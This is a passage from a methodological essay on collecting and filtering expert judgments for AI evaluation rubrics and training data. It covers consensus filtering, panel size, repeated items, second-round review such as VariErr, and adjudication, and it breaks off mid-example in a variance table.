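Deleting items on which the experts disagree misses most contested items when panels are small. Suppose 70 per cent of qualified experts would accept a certain reply and 30 per cent would reject it, and the developer asks two of them at random. Both accept with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, and both reject with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. The two therefore agree 58 per cent of the time, and the item is kept as if it were settled. In 9 of every 58 such cases, or about 16 per cent, the label is the minority's answer.

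| Split among all experts | Two raters unanimous | Of these, minority's answer | Three raters unanimous | Of these, minority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 82% | 1.2% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 80–20 | 68% | 5.9% | 52% | 1.5% |
| 70–30 | 58% | 15.5% | 37% | 7.3% |
| 60–40 | 52% | 30.8% | 28% | 22.9% |

Suppose a batch of 1,000 items contains 600 on which all experts agree and 400 on which they split 70 to 30. Two raters will agree on the 600 and on about 232 of the others, or 832 in total. If the developer deletes the 168 on which they disagree, agreement in the batch rises from 83 to 100 per cent. But more than a quarter of the remaining items are still contested, and about 36 of them are labelled with the minority's answer. A fresh pair of raters would agree on only 88 per cent of the filtered batch. Agreement reaches 100 per cent only because the same ratings were used to choose the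 items and to measure agreement on them.

Deleting items on which raters disagree works much better when the items have right answers. Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82 per cent of items, and only 1.2 per cent of those agreed labels will be wrong, compared with 10 per cent for a single rater. Deletion therefore works well for questions about drug doses but poorly for judgments about whether a reply was kind enough. The raters' verdicts alone don't show which kind of item is being filtered.

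HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, takes a less drastic approach. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians validated HealthBench. OpenAI also offers a smaller consensus version built on 34 criteria, which Zhang and colleagues describe as behaviours on which the physicians agreed strongly, such as telling a user with an emergency to get care. OpenAI published the full set too, so anyone can compare a model's results on the consensus criteria with its results on the rest.

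Zhang and colleagues chose the consensus version because it provides a steadier target. They trained three small models on its user-facing conversations, using their own criteria for the reward, and the models' scores ended 40 to 67 per cent higher than they started. But the researchers also tested the models on the consensus version, so these scores would not show whether the training had made the models worse at questions that divide physicians.

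### Keeping criteria by vote

Voting can also decide which criteria go into a rubric. Gong and colleagues compiled lists of the questions that a competent doctor should ask each of 5,200 invented patients. Language models drafted the questions from medical guidelines, and other models scored the drafts and sent weak ones back for revision. Three experts then voted "keep" or "delete" on each question, with comments, and questions with at least two "keep" votes stayed in. The process produced more than 60,000 criteria.

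Human review of this kind should catch many irrelevant or mistaken questions that a model proposes. But three votes are too few to be reliable for questions on which experts differ. If 70 per cent of experts would keep a question, a majority of three randomly chosen voters will discard it 22 per cent of the time, and a question that only 30 per cent would keep will be kept just as often. After the vote, a question that won two to one is labelled "key" in the same way as one that won three to nothing.

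In scoring, a model playing the doctor gets credit for asking the questions on the list and none for asking a question that lost the vote, even if one of the three experts considered it essential. The best model that Gong and colleagues tested matched about 52 per cent of the list. They don't report how many candidates the experts discarded or whether other experts would have kept them, so part of the missing 48 per cent could reflect differences in habit among sensible doctors, though it may well be a small part.

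Zhu and colleagues used a stricter vote, with language models as the voters. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removed errors and grouped proposals that meant the same thing. The final rubric included only criteria that all three models had proposed in some form. The researchers call it a consensus rubric, though no clinician took part in the vote.

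The researchers asked two medical experts to assess the criteria afterwards, without telling them where the criteria came from. On 17 questions, both experts rated 99.3 per cent of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86 per cent of the criteria from a single model. The researchers then trained a small model on each kind of rubric, using the same 5,166 prompts. On the hard portion of HealthBench, the model trained on consensus rubrics scored 32.7, and the models trained on single-source rubrics scored between 23.6 and 26.0.

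In the same comparison, the starting model scored 87 on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. Training with single-source rubrics lowered the score to between 81 and 83, and training with consensus rubrics lowered it to 45. Two further changes to how the training method handled scoring and ties raised it to 75. Each variant was trained only once, and nobody has shown that the missing criteria caused the drop. Still, someone who looked only at the medical benchmark would have missed this large decline.

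Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity can exclude useful criteria that only one or two models proposed, but they didn't measure how often this happened. The three models made 60 to 90 proposals per question, and the final rubrics contain about 9.5 criteria each, not counting two general ones that every rubric shares. If each criterion combines three matching proposals, then as a rough estimate, fewer than half of the proposals survived. Some of the rest were wrong, and some were cut by a cap of ten per question. But experts found about 86 per cent of single-model criteria relevant, so it would be surprising if most of the discarded proposals were useless.

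Models can also make the same mistake, as the three in *HALLMARK* tended to. If all three proposed the same wrong criterion, it would look like the safest one in the rubric unless the reviewing model caught it.

### Instructions that settle the answer

Instructions can produce agreement before anyone filters the data. Röttger and colleagues distinguish between descriptive and prescriptive instructions, and the same split among experts means different things under each. If the developer asks the five clinicians, "Would you be comfortable with this reply?", the instruction is descriptive, and a three-to-two split is a finding about clinicians. If the developer instead writes, "Reject any reply that does not ask about suicide," the instruction is prescriptive. The reply plainly doesn't ask, so anyone who accepts it has misread or ignored the rule.

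Balagopalan and colleagues also found, in 2023, that people produce different labels when asked for facts than when asked whether something breaks a rule. Developers often treat the two questions as interchangeable. A developer might ask raters whether a reply mentions suicide, and then apply the rule by computer. This is cheap, and the raters will agree. But a clinician asked whether the reply violated a duty of care might have made allowances, for example because the user had only said that she was tired of her job, so the computed labels would contain violations that no clinician had found.

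Calibration sessions lie somewhere between instruction and persuasion. Typically, raters judge a few sample items, compare their verdicts and hear what a senior colleague would have said. Some will discover that they had overlooked the crisis line or misunderstood the scale, and their judgment will improve. Others will only learn what the senior colleague likes, and raters who are paid for matching the majority have an extra reason to learn it.

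Discussion can change experts' minds or teach them a rule, and both raise agreement, so the agreement figure cannot distinguish them. If all five clinicians reject the reply after a session, the developer could ask each of them privately whether she would have rejected it without the house rule. Five yeses would suggest that the discussion changed some minds, while three noes would suggest that it taught a rule. In Akyürek and colleagues' pipeline, a second expert gave feedback to each task's author, which may have had either effect or both. The paper reports nothing that would distinguish the two.

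*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for prescriptive instructions. Berlin and Swanda work on content moderation at Cisco, where a category such as "harassment" is usually defined in a sentence or a paragraph. They replaced the short definition with a document of more than 300 lines, containing required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. They then had language models label real ChatGPT conversations using each version. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in 24.1 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 1.0 per 1,000 with the long definition. Disagreement between another pair of models fell 57-fold.

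These reductions are large, and a company that has to explain its decisions to customers would surely want them. But harassment is rare in this traffic (the weighting assumes fewer than 9 conversations in 1,000), so most of the agreement is about harmless conversations. Two models that never flagged anything would agree on all 1,000. The long definition also gets some of its consistency from exclusions, such as fiction with no real target, and someone could contest each of them.

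An early version of Berlin and Swanda's definition of harassment required a real, identifiable target and excluded political criticism of public figures. When they tested it on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, it missed 65 per cent of the conversations that human annotators had labelled as harassment. All four annotators had agreed on 23 of the 26 misses. Most involved requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. After several rounds of revision, the definition still missed 48 per cent. Two models that applied the first version perfectly would have agreed completely and missed the same conversations.

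Berlin and Swanda also compared three people with three language models on 392 HarmBench conversations. Everyone read the same long definition, so only the raters differed. For non-violent crime, the people failed to reach unanimity on 301 per 1,000 conversations, and the models on 84. For harassment the gap was small, with 43 for the people and 38 for the models. Berlin and Swanda suggest that people cannot keep such a long document in mind and fall back on intuition.

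The intuition that piracy isn't really a crime may explain much of the gap on non-violent crime. The definition lists piracy as a crime, but when a user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free, three of the four annotators did not flag it. Berlin and Swanda mention 100 similar cases. Since 301 per 1,000 is about 118 conversations, piracy alone could account for most of the human disagreement. Those three annotators were wrong by the written rule, but the same labels would have expressed a fairly common view if someone had asked for their own opinion.

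Even the 300-line definition did not settle every case. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the remaining disagreements between leading models and found that most were genuinely ambiguous. Each model had relied on a different provision that was actually in the definition, and a person could choose between them only by bringing her own view of how suspicious to be of users. Still, the definition had achieved something real by limiting disagreement to a smaller and stranger set of cases.

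### Splitting a judgment into yes-or-no parts

A developer can also break a broad judgment into small factual questions. Instead of asking the five clinicians whether the reply to the distressed user is acceptable, the developer could ask whether it expresses sympathy, gives a crisis line, suggests contacting someone and asks about suicide. All five would answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last. Agreement between pairs of clinicians would rise from 40 to 100 per cent, but three would still accept the reply and two would still reject it.

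Zhang and colleagues at Google built RubricsTree on this principle to grade the answers of health assistants. It has more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in a tree from broad topics down to specific checks, and a language model selects the ones relevant to each question. A panel of eight health researchers and engineers and one physician developed the tree from about 4,000 users' queries.

RubricsTree's headline result is a rise in the intraclass correlation between the automatic judge's scores and those of a separate six-person panel, which included one physician. The correlation was 0.291 with an older Google framework that scored answers against broad principles, and 0.876 with RubricsTree. This correlation does not measure how much the six panelists agreed with each other. RubricsTree also uses different criteria and weights from the older framework, so the experiment does not show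 how much of the improvement came from splitting broad principles into yes-or-no questions.

A test by Zhang and colleagues provides better evidence that the higher agreement was not just on the surface. They replaced users' health data with plausible but false values, such as wrong blood-pressure readings, and checked whether each system gave the resulting answers lower scores. RubricsTree did so in at least 97 per cent of cases for every type of question, while the older framework did so in 48 to 59 per cent, little better than chance. A system that had only learned to copy its panel would not be expected to pass this test. RubricsTree was less reliable when the researchers removed care instructions, catching 63 to 76 per cent of those cases.

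So splitting can make a judge more accurate about things that are true or false, but someone still has to decide how much each one matters. RubricsTree divides the weight equally among the branches at each level, so each of *n* criteria on the same branch gets 1/*n* of that branch's weight. The reply to the distressed user meets three of its four criteria and would score 0.75. The two clinicians who rejected it would presumably give the missing question about suicide far more than a quarter of the weight. Adding a fifth criterion about politeness would reduce that question's share to a fifth, even if the clinicians considered it as important as before.

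The MERG study (2026) found that more detailed rubrics raised agreement in codified fields and lowered it in subjective ones. This is probably because more detail leads graders in a codified field to the same written standard, while in a subjective field it may give them more considerations, which they weigh differently. If so, the drop in agreement could mean that the graders were thinking harder about the answers, and it would be a mistake for a developer to go back to the simpler rubric to restore the old figure.

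### Keeping a record of what was contested

The simplest alternative to deleting a disputed criterion is to mark it as disputed. Gong and colleagues' process already produces the necessary information, because each candidate criterion receives three votes. A rubric could store "kept, 2 to 1" next to the criterion, and the developer could report scores with and without such criteria. Under the first clinician's rubric for distressed users, a reply that does everything except ask about suicide gets a score of 0.50. If that criterion is marked as disputed, the developer can report that the reply earned all 5 points the clinicians agree on and none of the 5 they dispute. This is much more informative than 0.50 alone and requires one extra column.

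Some disputes go away when the criterion states its conditions. Clinicians who disagree about whether a chatbot should always ask about suicide may agree that it should ask when the user mentions a plan. They may also agree that, if it asks, it should tell the user what to do if the answer is yes. Similarly, one of Akyürek and colleagues' categories gives credit to answers that state their assumptions and explain how the law would apply to different facts. An answer can then earn points for showing where lawyers would disagree instead of picking a side. Conditions help less when clinicians agree on every fact but want different things from a chatbot. The developer then has to choose between them and should record that it did.

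Developers can publish what they removed, because a lone dissenting vote is sometimes the only sign of a problem. Only one of Berlin and Swanda's four annotators flagged a request for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was exaggerated. The researchers looked into it and found that their definition of hate speech omitted genocide denial. A majority vote would have recorded the request as harmless, and deleting split items would have removed the evidence of this gap.

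Publication would also let outsiders measure the losses from these pipelines, which mostly go unmeasured. Zhu and colleagues keep the original proposals, the review decisions and the filtering counts, so the data for such a check exist in at least one case. A developer could draw 100 discarded criteria at random and ask new experts whether each is valid, without telling them that the criteria had been discarded. That sample would estimate the share of discarded criteria that are valid to within about 10 percentage points. If the experts judged 40 of the 100 valid, a pipeline that had discarded 10,000 criteria would have lost roughly 4,000 valid ones.

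## Collecting judgments so that errors and defensible differences can be told apart

When two of five clinicians reject a reply that the others accept, the verdicts don't show whether the two made a mistake, pictured a different user or hold a stricter standard. Developers often notice the split after the clinicians have finished, and can then only guess at the cause. They can learn much more by choosing the panel deliberately, asking for more than a verdict, repeating some items and holding a second round.

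### Choosing the panel

A panel can't show how two schools of thought differ if everyone on it belongs to the same one. The developer should ask a few practitioners which camps exist in their field, and recruit from each. For replies to distressed users, one camp might be clinicians who insist on asking directly about suicide, and the other those who don't. If 30 per cent of clinicians belong to the stricter camp, a random panel of five will include none of them about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). Recruiting from each camp removes this risk, but it takes longer because the developer has to search beyond one hospital or one contractor's list.

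A panel's vote doesn't estimate the profession's vote if the stricter camp makes up a different share of the panel than of the profession. Suppose the developer recruits two clinicians from the stricter camp, who reject an item, and three from the other camp, who accept it. The panel's rejection rate is 40 per cent, but if the stricter camp makes up 30 per cent of the profession, the better estimate of the profession's rejection rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 30 per cent. A developer who doesn't know the size of each camp should report the camps separately.

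### How many raters will reveal a split

If a share *p* of all experts would accept an item, the chance that *k* randomly chosen experts disagree about it is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

If experts split 70–30 on an item, the chance that randomly chosen raters will show any disagreement is 42 per cent with two raters, 63 per cent with three, 83 per cent with five and 97 per cent with ten. The chance is lower when the minority is smaller.

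| Split among all experts | Two raters | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 18% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 80–20 | 32% | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| 70–30 | 42% | 63% | 83% | 97% |
| 60–40 | 48% | 72% | 91% | 99% |

If experts are split 70–30 on an answer, a panel of five raters will usually reveal the disagreement but can't measure it well. In 16 per cent of such panels, most raters will favour the answer that only 30 per cent of experts prefer. To estimate the split to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need about 80 raters, which is too expensive for a single reply when the raters are psychiatrists.

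Larger panels also produce more false alarms. Suppose every clinician would accept a certain reply on reflection, but each has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting it by mistake. A panel of five will split 23 per cent of the time, and a panel of ten 40 per cent of the time. A developer who adds raters without a way to recognise mistakes will therefore find more disagreement of both kinds, mistaken and defensible.

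If the developer only wants a reliable average score, a pilot can set the panel size. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of language models' drawings, uses a pilot of 30 drawings to estimate the correlation ρ between two people's ratings of the same drawing. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula for a target reliability of 0.75 gives

$$k = \frac{3(1-\rho)}{\rho},$$

rounded up. A correlation of 0.39, which an earlier collection of drawings had for creativity, calls for five raters. Because 30 drawings give only a rough estimate, the researchers base the count on the lower end of its confidence interval, with a cap of 25 ratings per drawing. This is a careful way to buy a stable average, though not to find out whether the panel has two camps.

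### More items or more raters per item

Every extra rater uses money that could have paid for another item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this trade-off by simulation, using five datasets in which several people had judged each item. They simulated a model A whose answers followed the same distribution as the human raters', and a model B whose answers were partly noise. They looked for the smallest number of judgments that would reliably show A to be better.

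The number of judgments required, and the best number of raters per item, depended mainly on how the models were scored. Accuracy was the share of items on which a model's most common answer matched the raters' most common answer, while total variation measured how far a model's whole distribution of answers was from the raters'. On social media comments rated for toxicity, with 30 per cent noise in model B, accuracy required 2,500 judgments and worked best with one rater per comment, while total variation required 1,000 and worked best with 120 raters per comment. On chatbot conversations rated for safety, accuracy required 1,000 judgments and worked best with one rater per conversation, while total variation required 500 and worked best with 80.

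In *Building better AI benchmarks*, which summarises the work for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) advise that one to five raters per item are often too few to capture the range of opinion, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 judgments in total can be enough. But at 120 judgments per comment, 1,000 judgments cover only about eight comments. That may be enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same distribution, but eight conversations can't represent what distressed users write to a chatbot. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't collect new data to check their results.

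Other studies suggest that the budget often has to be larger. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated numerical ratings instead of categories. Pandita and Homan report that even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to tell two models apart by their average error, a total of 25,000 judgments that few test sets have.

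Both simulations treated each judgment as independent of the rater's other judgments. In practice, a strict clinician is strict about hundreds of replies, so 5,000 judgments from ten people contain less information than 5,000 from 500 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by resampling whole raters or batches instead of separate judgments. For the toxicity comments, the number of judgments needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For the safety conversations, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 when models were scored by average error. Developers can make this correction only if they store an identifier for each rater, which many public datasets omit.

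Some evidence instead favors rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, one rating on each of *n* documents gave more stable system rankings than two ratings on each of *n*/2. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the simulations. When Pandita and colleagues added only a little noise to model B, going from one rater to ten made total variation less reliable, and the benefit came with larger panels. A developer that moves from one rater to two may therefore pay for a second rating of each item and gain very little from it.

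The best number of raters also depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), a few raters per item are enough to teach a model roughly how spread out people's answers are, but teaching it which items are more uncertain than others takes many raters.

For expert data, I would divide the judgments unevenly across items. With 1,500 judgments, for example, a developer could have three experts judge each of 350 items and ten experts judge each of another 45. The 350 items cover more of the data, while the 45 give a better idea of how often experts disagree. The developer should choose the 45 at random, because choosing items for their disagreement would exaggerate how common it is.

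### The first round

Each expert should finish her judgments before she sees anyone else's. This takes almost no effort, since the software only has to hide the other answers. For each item she gives a verdict, a sentence or two of reasons, her confidence, and any missing fact that would change her answer.

The extra answers can distinguish experts whose verdicts look the same. Suppose one clinician mistakenly rejects the reply because "it gives no crisis line", when the last sentence contains one. Another rejects it because it doesn't ask about suicide, is 90 per cent confident, and can't think of a fact that would change her mind. She probably has a different standard. A third accepts the reply but would reject it if the user were fifteen, so the item lacks information that matters to her. If some clinicians explain why the reply is safe to send and others compare it with what they would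 have written, the instructions are unclear. If confidence is low and no one could supply a fact that would raise it, there is probably real uncertainty about what the user will do.

Experts' written reasons are worth collecting because a colleague can check them against the reply, which isn't possible with a bare "reject". However, the reasons people write can differ from their actual motives, and a tired expert may write the same reason over and over.

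Asking annotators how confident they are can partly make up for having few of them. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), people labelling photographs expressed their uncertainty instead of only picking one label. A classifier trained on these responses from about six annotators per image did about as well as one trained on labels from about 51. But expressing uncertainty takes longer, and the advantage was no longer clear once the researchers counted the annotators' total time. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) also uses annotators' confidence to get more from a small pool. Its method assumes that each item has one true label and was tested on items with high agreement, so the results provide little evidence about contested ones.

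### Repeating items

A few weeks later, the developer can mix some items each expert has already judged into her new work, without telling her which they are. Repeating one item in ten adds 10 per cent to the cost of the first round. The repeats mainly reveal slips and judgments that could have gone either way.

Suppose a clinician judges 50 items again and gives the same verdict on 45. If her mistakes are random and she makes them at rate *e*, the chance of two matching verdicts is (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Setting this to 0.90 gives an error rate of about 5 per cent. Two clinicians with identical standards and this error rate would also agree on about 90 per cent of items. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, random mistakes account for only about 10 of the 30 points of disagreement, and the rest must have a more lasting cause. (For scores, a variance decomposition does the same job in more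 detail.)

With only 50 repeats, the 90 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and an expert who remembers her first verdict will look more consistent than she is. Repeats also miss some errors, because a clinician who misunderstood the instructions the first time will probably misunderstand them in the same way again.

### Judging one's own earlier answers

In the second round, the experts see one another's reasons and judge whether each is valid. The most useful example for this step is VariErr, a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built in *VARIERR NLI* to separate mistakes from legitimate differences.

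Their task was natural language inference, in which a reader sees two statements and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The researchers took 500 pairs to which earlier annotators had given at least two different answers. Four annotators, all linguists or linguistics students, labeled the pairs independently. They could give a pair more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. They produced 1,933 labels with explanations.

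At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, without names and with their own mixed in. Each person judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgments. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error for a pair if none of the people who had chosen it still stood by their explanation. The researchers kept all other labels and counted pairs with more than one remaining label as real variation.

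One pair concerned newspaper inserts. The first statement gave a price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second said that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second statement as true, but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the explanation for this label. Two others wrote that the question is open because the text gives a minimum price but no maximum, and everyone accepted this explanation. The fourth marked the statement as false because the text mentions cents and not dollars. Two colleagues accepted that explanation, but the fourth annotator no longer did, so the label counted as an error.

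Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 88.6 per cent. Of the 878 different labels that the 500 pairs had received, 129 turned out to be errors. The remaining 749 still came to 1.5 labels per pair, so much of the variation remained after the errors were removed. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that the annotators who wrote them had rejected, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that a majority of the other annotators accepted. The rise to 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because removing answers that other annotators reject will almost always raise agreement.

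The researchers also tested whether anyone could find the errors without asking the authors. They used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, then counted the real errors in each method's top 100.

| Method of ranking | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | About 15 |
| Best standard error-detection software | About 24 |
| Rarity of the label among 100 crowd workers | 35 |
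| GPT-4, after reading the explanations | 46 |
| Judgments of the other three annotators | 47 |

Three trained people who had read the reasons were better at finding errors than votes from 100 crowd workers who had not. This is encouraging for expert panels, which are usually small. But even the best method was wrong about more than half of the 100 answers it ranked as most likely to be errors, at least according to the later judgments of the people who gave those answers. A developer who let colleagues decide what counts as an error would have deleted many answers that those people still defended.

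The second look in VariErr is also an imperfect test. People can defend a mistake out of stubbornness, or abandon a reasonable answer because everyone else chose another, and the VariErr rule would count that abandoned answer as an error. A simple improvement would be to have each expert reconsider her own reason before she sees the others, and again afterwards. If she withdraws it before seeing them, she probably made a mistake, whereas a change that comes only after she sees the majority is harder to interpret.

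For expert panels, I would also use the colleagues' judgments, which lead to four cases.

| | Most colleagues find the reason sound | Most colleagues find it unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **The author stands by it** | Keep it as a defensible difference | Have an outside expert check it |
| **The author withdraws it** | Ask what changed her mind | Treat it as an error |

The top right corner contains experts whose colleagues consider them wrong but who won't change their minds. Some are mistaken, and others are each the only member of their school of thought on the panel. Under a simple majority rule, the developer would discard both groups.

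VariErr concerns everyday language, and its results may not carry over to medicine or law. The annotators had no professional reputation or school of thought to defend, and everything they needed was in two short statements. A psychiatrist may be much less willing to say she was wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues say they can't be sure the method works beyond English inference without trying it. A developer could try it cheaply on 50 expert items with checkable answers and see whether the experts withdraw their wrong answers.

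### What the whole procedure costs

Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round (three minutes per pair) and about 15 hours on the second (28 seconds per judgment). At those speeds, five raters working on 500 items would need the following time.

| Step | Cost | Main source of disagreement it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting from each school of thought | Time to search | Different professional standards |
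| First round, with verdict and reasons | 130 hours | Missing information, unclear instructions |
| Repeating 50 items | 13 hours | Slips and close calls |
| Second round, with everyone judging every reason | 97 hours | Errors that people recognise when they look again |

Real clinical or legal items would take much longer, and the questions about confidence and missing facts would lengthen the first round. The second round grows quickly with panel size, because each new rater writes reasons and judges everyone else's. With ten raters, the first round would take 260 hours and the second about 390. To save money, the developer can send each reason to its author and two or three colleagues instead of the whole panel.

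The developer could also limit the second round to items the experts disagreed on. But this would miss cases where experts agreed for bad reasons, so the round should also include at least a random sample of the unanimous items.

### Whether raters' differences last

If experts differ because of their standards, the same differences should recur. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such patterns in VariErr and a second dataset, in which four people scored how closely two sentences matched in meaning. The four VariErr annotators clearly had different tendencies. For example, one chose "leaves it open" most often, and another chose "makes it false" most often.

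The researchers then tested whether a simple program could tell which of the four annotators had written an answer. They turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and removed as much as they could of what came from the sentences themselves. The program identified the annotator from a single answer 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It was right 96.4 per cent of the time when they averaged 50 answers by the same person.

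A person's habits are hard to see in one judgment but very clear in 50, which is another reason to store rater identifiers. Some of these habits are only ways of writing. Features such as the length of the explanation and the use of words like "might" were enough to identify the annotator from a single answer about half the time. Chen and colleagues could still recognise people from groups of answers after removing what such features could predict, but they do not claim that what remains is purely a style of reasoning.

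These results don't show that annotators would give the same label again, because nobody in this analysis judged an item twice. A lasting difference also isn't necessarily a defensible one. For example, a clinician who always forgets to read the last sentence of a reply would be easy to recognise, but the difference would come from a mistake. The developer needs the repeat judgments to see whether a difference lasts and the second round to see whether it stands up to criticism.

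### Discussion and senior adjudicators

In a second round, the experts can give anonymous judgments. Two more familiar methods are to have them discuss the item until they agree or to let a senior colleague decide.

Discussion, like a calibration session, can correct oversights and misunderstandings. It works faster than written judgments because the experts can ask each other follow-up questions.

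Conventional adjudication causes problems when the facts are settled and the experts still disagree. As Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe it, annotators talk until they agree on one label, and any label that someone changed along the way counts as an error. A clinician who gives in because the meeting has run late would be recorded as having been wrong. A developer that requires consensus will get a single label for each contested item without learning that the experts disagreed about it.

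Rank and confidence can also decide the outcome. *The Judgment Paradox* (Phan, 2026) collects research on this danger. Asch's experiments found that people shift their judgments towards a group's, and Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found that people trust advisers more when they sound more confident. Doctors have reason to sound confident. In a 2017 study of 594 trainee general practitioners in Australia, Cooke and colleagues identified reluctance to disclose uncertainty about diagnosis or treatment as a distinct, measurable response. None of this research tested doctors rating chatbots, but a junior doctor with a good objection might well keep quiet after a confident consultant has spoken.

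A developer can get much of the benefit of discussion without requiring agreement. The experts first record their verdicts privately, then discuss only the facts and the instructions, and then vote again in private. Anyone who changes their verdict writes a line explaining why. Suppose three of the five clinicians accept a reply at first, and none do after the discussion. If one of the three writes that she hadn't noticed the user's mention of pills, the discussion corrected a mistake. If the other two write only that their colleague was convincing, the developer should keep their original verdicts alongside the new ones. The developer could also show those two the same reply a few months later to see which verdict they give.

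A senior adjudicator is usually the cheapest option, because one person reads only the disputed items. If experts disagree on 150 of 500 items and she spends three minutes on each, she will finish in seven and a half hours. She may well be the best person to spot a dangerous dose or a misread guideline. But when experts disagree because they follow different standards, she will apply her own school's view each time. The training data will look consistent, and people may mistake her preferences for the profession's.

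The developer could change the adjudicator's job instead of abolishing it. The developer can show her the experts' reasons without their names or ranks, and ask which reasons contain an error before asking which verdict she prefers. If she finds no error on either side, the item stays contested, even if the developer follows her preference. A second adjudicator from a different school could check a sample of her decisions.

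I would use discussion for items where the experts' reasons show a misunderstanding, an adjudicator where someone may have got a fact wrong, and anonymous judgments for the rest. We can use the first-round reasons to sort the items this way before paying for the second round.

### Phan's Rich Annotation Object

In April 2026, Ivan Phan, an independent researcher, proposed the Rich Annotation Object, a complete format for storing judgments of this kind. He says nobody has tested it.

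Each object holds one item and everything the experts said about it. Phan recommends panels of five whose members change between rounds. Each expert works alone and records a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1, a written justification, and notes on how to improve the model's answer. The expert also picks the main consideration behind the verdict from a short list, such as safety, factual accuracy or tone, and can add a secondary one. The object also stores each expert's qualifications and experience, but Phan opposes automatically giving senior experts extra weight.

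In the next step, which Phan calls cross-review, each expert reads her colleagues' judgments without names or credentials and says separately whether she agrees with the reasoning and with the verdict. She can also answer that she isn't qualified to judge. In his example, a psychiatrist reads a colleague's case for putting rapport with a suicidal user first. She finds the reasoning sound for lower-risk situations but rejects the verdict because this user is in immediate danger. A single agree-or-disagree button wouldn't record both answers.

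Experts have to explain their agreement as well as their disagreement. Phan argues that two people who prefer the same answer for different good reasons provide stronger evidence than two who both liked its polish. This seems right to me, but it takes a lot of work. If each expert reviews every colleague, five experts will write 20 reviews per item, and seven will write 42.

Finally, software and perhaps human reviewers label the type of disagreement, such as noise, unclear instructions, or differences in professional framework or culture. An item can have several labels. The original verdicts always stay in the object, so a developer can still take a majority vote.

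The automatic labelling looks like the weakest part. Phan suggests that when experts cite the same consideration but reach different verdicts, the item is probably borderline, whereas citing different considerations suggests that they are using different frameworks. But the clinician who wants a direct question about suicide and the one who thinks a chatbot shouldn't open a risk assessment would probably both choose "safety". The software would then label the reply borderline, even though the clinicians disagree because they belong to different schools. The format also has no field for a missing fact that would change the expert's answer, though a developer could easily add one.

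Phan discusses seven ways his proposal could fail, several of which apply to any procedure that collects reasons. Experts may drift towards the group's opinion over many rounds. To detect this, he would have them judge old items again within a different panel, on the theory that their changes of opinion will persist there only if they came from real learning. Junior experts may copy the vocabulary of their seniors. Experts in a hurry may write empty justifications or have a chatbot write them. Phan hopes that colleagues will notice such text and that experts will value the process enough not to cheat, but he admits that detection will get harder as models improve.

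Cross-review also can't catch a mistake that the whole panel shares. Five psychiatrists from different schools may all be out of date on the same new drug and may approve one another's reasoning about it. Phan suggests asking experts how confident they are that a question falls within their competence, as well as how confident they are in their answer. He also points out that experts who are paid by the item lose money when they decline one, so asking about competence will work only if the developer rewards honest reports.

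## Finding where the disagreement comes from

The variance components behind the ICC (items, raters and a remainder) can also help a developer find out why experts disagree. Statisticians call this analysis variance decomposition, or generalizability theory when they apply it to ratings. The results depend on who rated what and how often. Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about why clinicians disagree over chatbots' replies, and neither had anyone judge the same reply twice.

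### A rating as a sum

Suppose two clinicians each score the same four replies from 1 to 5.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Second clinician | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

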